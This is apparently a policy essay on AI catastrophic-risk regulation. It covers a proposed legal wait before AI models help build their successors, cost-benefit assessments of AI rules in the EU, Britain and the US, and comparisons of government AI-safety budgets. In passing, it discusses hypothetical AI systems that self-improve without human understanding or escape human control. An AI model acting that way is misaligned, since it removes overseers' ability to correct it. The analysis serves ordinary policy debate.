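In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legally required wait between finishing a much more capable AI model and using it to improve the next one. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

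The rule would target the step that is hardest to reverse. A company can delete a new model, but if an AI system has designed several generations of successors in ways nobody understands, it may be difficult to find where a fault began or to be sure it is gone. The company could still sell the model during the wait, so customers could benefit from it and researchers could learn from its use, which partly answers the objection that some learning requires deployment. However, Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

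A short wait doesn't have to reveal much to be worthwhile. If a year's delay costs 10, as in the deployment example, the thresholds are:

| Length of wait | Cost | Share of dangerous systems that testing must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 60 days | 1.6 | 2.1% |
| 90 days | 2.5 | 3.2% |

But time alone teaches very little. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 90 days without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. The benefit has to come from what researchers do during the wait, so the outside tests and the agency's power to extend the wait matter more than its initial length. Outside evaluators can already produce relevant information. Earlier in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An agency might reasonably require a longer wait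 after such a finding.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, in addition to delaying its next model's training. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to competition and investor pressure. Because everyone else shares the benefit of waiting, a voluntary wait will probably be too short.

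Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that it will take six more generations of models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay to AI progress would be shorter, since research continues during each wait.

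Lifland also wants to wait longer, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei disagree largely about how much researchers could learn in an extra year or two.

An agency that could extend the wait would not have to settle that dispute in advance. In the deployment example, another day costs about 0.03, so it is worthwhile if it lets testers catch at least 1 in 2,900 of the dangerous systems. The agency could extend the wait while testers were still finding serious problems at a useful rate. It should be cautious about ending the wait if they stopped finding any, because their tests might be unable to detect the problems that remained.

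## What official analyses of AI rules have counted

The European Union and Britain have published cost-benefit assessments of AI rules, and the United States has published a federal assessment of catastrophic risks that covers AI. The European and British assessments put no money value on preventing an AI catastrophe, and the American assessment's summary of the risk gives neither a value nor a probability. The British assessment explains how AI could lead to human extinction but does not include extinction in its totals.

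### When American agencies must weigh costs and benefits

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, directs federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant regulations. They should issue a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, unless the law requires otherwise. As signed, the order required the fullest analysis for rules that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The order allows for benefits that are hard to quantify, so an agency can justify a rule without showing that its benefits exceed its costs in dollars.

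Nobody can sue an agency for violating the order itself, but courts can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. A flawed cost-benefit analysis can be enough to show that it is. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The government had put a money value on other benefits but not on lower carbon emissions, which it considered too uncertain to value, and the court replied that their value was certainly not zero.

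Executive Order 14192, which reinstated the 2003 version of Circular A-4, added a second test that considers only costs. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations, explains the arithmetic in *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*. Agencies normally treat a rule as permanent and discount its costs at 7 percent, so a rule that costs $200 million every year has a present value of $2.9 billion. Delaying a $200 million reporting requirement by one year saves the equivalent of $14 million a year, so offsetting the rule would take more than fourteen such delays. An AI testing rule that cost $200 million a year would count the same in this test whether it saved thousands of lives or none. The order's exemption for national security might cover some AI rules.

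Much of AI policy falls outside both orders. A voluntary testing agreement between the government and a company is not a regulation. Congress can pass a law or fund $10 billion of safety research without a cost-benefit analysis, and neither order binds the states. Export controls can be regulations, but Congress has exempted most of them from public comment and ordinary court review, which removes much of the pressure to publish a careful analysis. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period, the statute would need no analysis, though the rules an agency wrote to carry it out might.

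### The European Union's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated the costs by starting with a single AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) assumes that an average system costs €170,000 to develop and that complying with the Act would add €6,000 to €7,000, which it treats as 4 to 5 percent. It then scales this up:

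€65 billion of AI investment × 4–5% ≈ €3 billion, if every system had to comply

€3 billion × 5–15% of systems that are high-risk ≈ €100 million to €500 million

Checks by outside bodies would add about €100 million. These totals leave out human oversight, which would cost a system's user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The 5 to 15 percent was an assumption, because legislators had not yet decided which systems would count as high-risk.

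The assessment describes the safety benefits only in words, as fewer deaths, injuries and material losses from AI in products and services, including software that manages critical utilities. Its section on safety does not discuss an AI catastrophe. The assessment does cite an estimate that a common European framework could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, but that figure doesn't measure safety. Legislators later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties are the part of the Act most closely related to catastrophic risk, and the 2021 estimates don't cover them.

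The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces a table from the draft assessment that marks "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable", defined there as impossible to calculate. The table's example is the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. The label is understandable for a right such as privacy, but governments routinely put a value on preventing deaths.

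The board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, rejected the first draft and approved the second. Its main remaining complaint was that the Commission had not justified its cost figures or given their sources. In its two opinions, the board did not ask the Commission to put a money value on safety. The Commission therefore published uncertain cost figures and no figure for the main benefit.

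### Britain's assessment

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three ways of regulating AI over ten years:

| Option | Costs | Benefits in money | Reduction in AI risks and harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators apply voluntary principles | £203 million | £36 million | Low |
| Existing regulators have a duty to consider the principles, with central support (preferred) | £387 million | £36 million | Medium |
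| A new AI regulator enforces requirements like the EU's | £7.57 billion | £57 million | High |

All the benefits in money are extra profits for AI companies, which the department expects to sell more if regulation makes the public trust AI. It assumes that the preferred option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Two fifths of that change would affect how risky AI products seem, which would make people slightly more willing to buy them:

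0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11.2 billion of sales × 10% profit margin ≈ £2.7 million in 2023

The department concedes that it had no data for some of these inputs, including the starting level of trust. In the supporting study, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, the consultancy Frontier Economics (2023) notes that most analyses of regulation concentrate on the cost of compliance. It also considered bans on some systems, consumer trust and the effect of uncertainty on investment. This makes the British analysis broader than many, but most of the additions concern the AI market.

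The assessment discusses existential risk as a harm that developers of artificial general intelligence could impose on everyone else. Someone might program such a system to do something devastating, or the system might pursue a useful goal by destructive means. The department calls it "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to manage these risks, but does not estimate how much any of the three options would reduce them.

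The department did make a rough estimate for discrimination. A 2018 study put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of this and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. Both percentages are illustrative. The result is nearly three times the benefits in the preferred option, but the department left it out of its totals.

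A similar illustration for extinction would have been easy to add. With 67 million people and an assumed £2 million per life, the preferred option, which had a net cost of £351 million, would break even if it lowered the probability of everyone's death by about 1 in 380,000, before discounting. Choosing a new regulator instead would break even if it lowered that probability by a further 1 in 19,000 or so. Ministers would still have had to judge whether either option would reduce the risk enough, but they would have known how large a reduction was needed.

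Benefits that the department did not price still influenced its decision. It preferred an option whose costs were more than ten times its monetised benefits, so it must have thought the unpriced benefits were worth the difference. Its choice implies that raising the reduction in harm from "low" to "medium", together with the other unpriced benefits, was worth at least £184 million, and that raising it again to "high" was worth less than about £7.2 billion. These limits are too far apart to be much use, and the department did not state or defend them.

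A later British assessment of AI policy, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), addresses the economic effects of copyright options.

### The American law on catastrophic risk

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on threats to human civilisation within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and, where "reasonably feasible and credible", the likelihood and consequences of each major threat. The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and "emerging technologies", but does not name AI. It does not require estimates of what reducing any of these risks would cost or be worth.

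Researchers at RAND carried out the first assessment for the department. It was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. It could also destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, or leave humans without control over their future.

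They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions about safety and use, among other things. Their summary gives firmer figures for natural dangers. An asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet strikes about once every 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000. The summary reports estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 percent, and it puts the potential economic destruction at hundreds of trillions of dollars. The summary gives no such range or sum for AI.

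Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities because they think even a structured survey of experts would probably be inadequate for a danger this new, and that comparing such different risks by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they trace how each disaster might unfold and where people could intervene. For AI, their options include pausing development until safety protocols exist and keeping the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm. They list no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe because they consider its possible course too uncertain.

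*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of legal and policy measures as still uncertain, so it surveys 24 American experts about which are most promising. Such a survey can help officials find useful measures, but it can't tell them how much to spend, because that depends on how far each measure lowers the risk.

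### The EPA's decision to stop valuing cleaner air

EPA also cited uncertainty when it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, which it had estimated for decades. It made the change in January 2026, in an analysis of a rule on combustion turbines. EPA argued that its earlier single estimates had led the public to think the agency understood these benefits better than it did. It said it would keep reporting changes in emissions, and would return to money values when it was "confident enough in the modeling".

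The omitted benefits can be large. In 2024, the EPA estimated that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reject EPA's reasoning. Both work at Resources for the Future, a research institution in Washington. Hubbell is partly defending his own work, since he led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating these benefits. He and Krupnick point out that EPA had long published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its main estimates, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly supported its methods. Federal agencies had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research into how fine particles affect health.

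Their most telling objection is that EPA kept its cost estimates even though those are uncertain too, partly because companies find cheaper ways to comply. The agency devotes six lines of its turbine rule analysis to uncertainty about costs and concludes that its estimates may be too high. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, the legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) complains more broadly that federal agencies "seem blind to key benefits" of the rules they are rolling back.

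EPA is right that a single figure can make an estimate look more certain than it is, but a range would solve that problem. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and its benefits could be anywhere from $2 billion to $20 billion. The rule passes even at the low end. If the agency leaves out the range, officials have to compare a $1 billion cost with a written description of the health benefits. They may still give that description weight, as the British department did with its unpriced benefits, but they can't tell whether the rule passes by a wide margin or a narrow one.

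If decades of research on air pollution are not enough to justify a money value, no estimate for AI catastrophe could meet EPA's standard. But EPA's worry about false confidence applies more strongly to AI, because estimates for fine particles are based on observed deaths, while estimates for AI rest largely on judgement. The doubt about fine particles is mostly about how many lives cleaner air saves, whereas some AI safety measures might increase the danger, so the range of estimated benefits for those measures should include negative values.

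Suppose officials in the worked example are confident that the programme would help, but think it could lower the probability of catastrophe by anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The benefit before discounting would then be between $479 million and $479 billion. That range is too wide to settle whether to spend $10 billion, but officials can see from it that the decision depends on how well the programme works.

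## What governments spend on AI safety

Several governments fund AI safety. The United States budgets about $15 million a year for the federal centre that tests advanced models. With the worked example's inputs and a 3 percent discount rate, ten years of spending at that level would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 28 million.

### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the federal government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

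Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts the centre's resources at about $15 million. That figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spreading over two years.

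For fiscal 2027, NIST asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, $16 million more than its $11 million base. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The agency would add 34 positions and expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four, which works out to about $4 million of the increase per extra report. *NIST Budget Update*, a June slide deck by Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the request at $28 million.

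The administration wanted this increase for CAISI while cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Two thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a hearing briefing, shows that most of NIST's other programmes would shrink too. CAISI is therefore a priority compared with the rest of the agency.

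Congress has not settled the fiscal 2027 budget, so the $27 million is still a request. The Senate's draft spending bills came out on 12 November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate amount for CAISI. The House version has $1.3 billion for NIST, including $275 million for projects chosen by members. Temporary funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

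A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is less than the administration requested, and Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending bills. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". Another draft bill, led by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop.

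### How much of the American money concerns catastrophe

CAISI does not publish a budget divided by type of risk. An overview of its testing by NIST (2026) includes:

- general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- dangerous uses in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology;
- Chinese models, including the political narratives they repeat;
- the resistance of AI agents to attacks.

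The biological tests directly concern catastrophic risk. Some cyber tests do too, if an attack on critical infrastructure could kill many people. Tests of general ability can help identify models that might escape human control, but they also have ordinary commercial uses. If we guess that half of CAISI's work concerns catastrophic risk, the relevant budget for fiscal 2026 would be about $7.5 million.

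The House bill focuses mostly on deliberate misuse. It lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It does not mention loss of human control, but a general clause would let the director study it.

American research grants are harder to count. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research in computing, had $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026. The president proposed $4.0 billion for 2027. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the House proposed a 20 percent cut and the Senate a modest increase. Very little of this money is for AI safety in the sense used here. The clearest example is a $20 million programme on safe learning systems that NSF began in 2023, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. Even if NSF had spent all $20 million in one year, it would have been about 0.2 percent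 of its budget.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, or roughly $90 million. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they can act without human control. A larger share of its work therefore probably concerns catastrophe than at CAISI, though it also studies fraud and other crime. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund from the institute and its partners for research on keeping AI systems under control.

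If the United States matched the British budget as a share of GDP, it would spend nearly $700 million a year. IFP gets $850 million by comparing shares of total government spending instead.

The European Commission's AI Office started in 2024 with about €46.5 million, or $54 million. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it also promotes European AI, so that figure overstates what the EU spends on safety. A 2025 tender is a better guide to spending on catastrophic risk. The office offered about €9 million over several years for outside help in assessing dangers from general-purpose models, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

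In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for a new institute. Both institutes also deal with harms less extreme than catastrophe.

### Why the totals vary

The American figure for fiscal 2026 changes more than tenfold with the definition of safety spending:

| What counts as AI safety spending | Amount |
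|---|---|
| Half of CAISI's appropriation, if half its work concerns catastrophe | $5 million |
| CAISI's appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| CAISI's appropriation and its share of the loan | About $15 million |
| All of NIST's work on AI | $56 million |

A wider definition of AI safety spending could add far more. Congress is considering a law for a shared national computing service for AI researchers, which Obernolte says would help them develop "safe and trustworthy AI", though most of that computing would probably go to ordinary research. Biodefence is similarly hard to classify, because vaccines protect people whether or not AI helped to design the virus. The biodefence plans in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $17.6 billion a year. Counting just 1 percent of that as AI safety spending would add $176 million, three times everything NIST spends on AI.

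The amount an agency commits in a year can also differ from its appropriation. In fiscal 2025, NIST had a $51.0 million appropriation for AI but committed only $38.2 million of its funds. It expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation. Measured by commitments, spending would nearly double in a year when appropriations rose by a tenth.

### Private and philanthropic spending

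Companies and charities also pay for safety work, but their spending should be counted separately from government budgets. Rough estimates put philanthropic grants for AI safety at about $100 million in 2024, with the largest share from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In October 2025, OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it did not say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it.

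AI companies probably spend more than charities do, though none publishes a comparable figure. Anthropic, for example, has moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. At the $1 million per researcher assumed earlier, these employees alone cost over $100 million a year, nearly seven times CAISI's budget. However, some of their work also improves the company's products.

### Comparison with three benchmarks

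Shulman and Thornley's package allows up to $10 billion over ten years for AI, or $1 billion a year. Jones's minimum of 1 percent of GDP is $310 billion a year. The worked example falls between them, at $42 billion a year for ten years. These payments are equivalent to $357 billion today, which is what the programme is worth at a 3 percent discount rate if the catastrophe would come in ten years.

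The last three columns show how many times larger each benchmark is than the budget.

| Budget | Amount per year | Shulman and Thornley ($1 billion) | Worked example ($42 billion) | Jones ($310 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 67 | 2,800 | 21,000 |
| CAISI, requested for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 37 | 1,600 | 11,000 |
| All NIST work on AI, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 18 | 750 | 5,500 |
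| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | $90 million | 11 | 470 | 3,400 |
| EU AI Office, initial budget | $54 million | 19 | 780 | 5,700 |
| Canadian institute, yearly average | $7 million | 140 | 6,000 | 44,000 |
| *Separate: philanthropic grants, 2024* | *$100 million* | *10* | *420* | *3,100* |

The benchmarks are American, so the rows for other countries only give a sense of scale. A fairer comparison for Britain is 1 percent of British GDP, about £30 billion, which is roughly 460 times the institute's budget.

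CAISI's budget is 1/67 of what it should be by one benchmark and 1/21,000 by the other, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of the gap by a factor of 310.

None of the benchmarks is firm enough to serve as a target. Shulman and Thornley's is the most modest and the closest to an actual programme, but they give no source for it. The $42 billion is a ceiling, at which the programme's benefits would only equal its cost. It assumes that the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000. If the reduction were only 1 in 10 million, the ceiling would be $42 million a year, less than NIST already spends on AI. Jones's figure is the weakest because, with consistent units, his central case justifies no spending at all, so even CAISI's budget would be too large.

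### Why budgets are so small

Officials may think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, but they would have to put the risk extremely low to justify a budget of only $15 million. If ten years of CAISI's work removed a thousandth of the decade's risk, the work would pass the cost-benefit test as long as that risk was at least about 1 in 28,000. Ord's estimate of the risk is nearly 300 times higher than that threshold.

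Doubt about what the money achieves is a better explanation. A legislator who accepts that the risk is 1 percent can still ask how much another $10 million would reduce it, and Obernolte's remark shows how little even a supporter can say in reply. NIST measures the success of CAISI's expansion by the number of reports it publishes, which does little to answer that question because even an accurate report may not change anything.

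Countries also share the benefits of prevention, but the incentive to let others pay does not explain why American spending falls short of the three benchmarks, because the benchmarks count only benefits to Americans. It also fits poorly with the differences between countries. The United States has the most to gain in total, so it should be the least willing to rely on others, yet Britain, with about a fifth of the population, spends six times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI. Something else must explain the difference. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and its government made the institute a national project.

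Political incentives probably matter more. Voters can't see a catastrophe that didn't happen, so a legislator gets little credit for preventing one. American spending on asteroids was similarly small despite wide public support for the work. The House science committee also voted unanimously for CAISI but put off the question of money. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

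Budgets also change much more slowly than AI. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. IFP notes that the administration wrote its $27 million request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. IFP also says that the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

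### Whether there is enough to spend the money on

A shortage of good projects could explain a small budget even if everybody took the risk seriously. IFP tested this by listing the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI and estimating the cost of each. It took $350,000 a year as the full cost of a technical employee and compared its staffing with that of similar organisations. A minimal centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could do everything in the plan would need $84 million:

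| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Computing, contracts, management and other overheads | About $32 million |

The estimate comes from an advocate for the centre, but it is specific enough for critics to challenge each item. IFP thinks that research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack could employ many more people before the benefit of adding more fell much. CAISI could therefore probably make good use of more than $15 million.

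The list offers much less support for the larger benchmarks. At $350,000 each, $1 billion a year would pay for nearly 2,900 people and $42 billion for 120,000. Few people have the necessary skills, and government pay makes it harder to attract them. The highest salary among the 34 new posts in NIST's request is about $169,000. The House bill would let CAISI pay more to certain experts, up to a limit of 15. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove that limit, but withdrew it too.

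Governments may also expect AI companies to do the work themselves. This is partly sensible, because companies know their own systems best. IFP assigns few staff to measuring general abilities because industry already does it well. But companies have too little reason to look for dangers that would delay a profitable product. They also keep much of what they learn secret from competitors, and officials who rely on them may not find out about a danger in time.

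Congress does not have to compare CAISI's budget with the value of any reduction in risk, and the debate has mostly been about what the centre's duties cost. Even IFP argues for $84 million by noting that it is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. That comparison shows that the sum is small for the federal government, but not that the programme is worth funding.

The shortage of skilled people and doubt about results are good reasons not to spend $42 billion next year, but they do little to justify stopping at $15 million instead of $84 million. Slow budgeting and weak political incentives explain that smaller gap more convincingly.

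### Whether the next dollar is well spent

The value of extra spending depends on the project it pays for, even when a government's budget is far below a benchmark. The benchmarks describe whole programmes and don't measure the value of the next dollar. A government spending a thousandth of the ideal amount could still waste an increase on tests that repeat what companies have already published.

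The increase could even raise the risk if its main effect were to bring more capable systems into use sooner, before anyone knew how to control them. NIST's first stated purpose for CAISI's expansion is to "accelerate AI innovation", followed by global adoption of American AI, though reliable testing may well serve both innovation and safety.

Supporters of more spending can reply that an extra dollar is most likely to be useful when a budget is small, because returns usually fall as a programme grows. A centre that cannot yet carry out its assigned tasks has probably not funded all of its best projects. Raising CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to $84 million for ten years would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by only about 1 in 6 million.

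Whether the increase would achieve that depends on more than the quality of the tests. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance over the decade that a company builds a model that would cause a catastrophe, the extra money raises the chance of detecting the danger by 1 percentage point, and someone acts on the warning half the time:

0.1% × 1% × 50% = 1 in 200,000

That is about 30 times what the increase needs to achieve. But if the chance that anyone acts is 1 percent, the reduction is 1 in 10 million and the increase fails the cost-benefit test. The House bill gives CAISI no regulatory or enforcement power. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using information a company shares with CAISI to regulate that company's related activity. CAISI could still warn the National Security Council, and a company might stop voluntarily, so the chance of action is not zero. But giving some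 agency the authority to act on a bad result could increase the value of CAISI's tests more than doubling their number would.

A government that is unsure can also raise the budget in steps. If CAISI received $84 million and its evaluations changed no decisions, Congress could cut the money the following year, having lost less than $70 million. To judge the results, though, Congress would need NIST to record which releases, safeguards or policies changed because of its tests, as well as how many reports it published.
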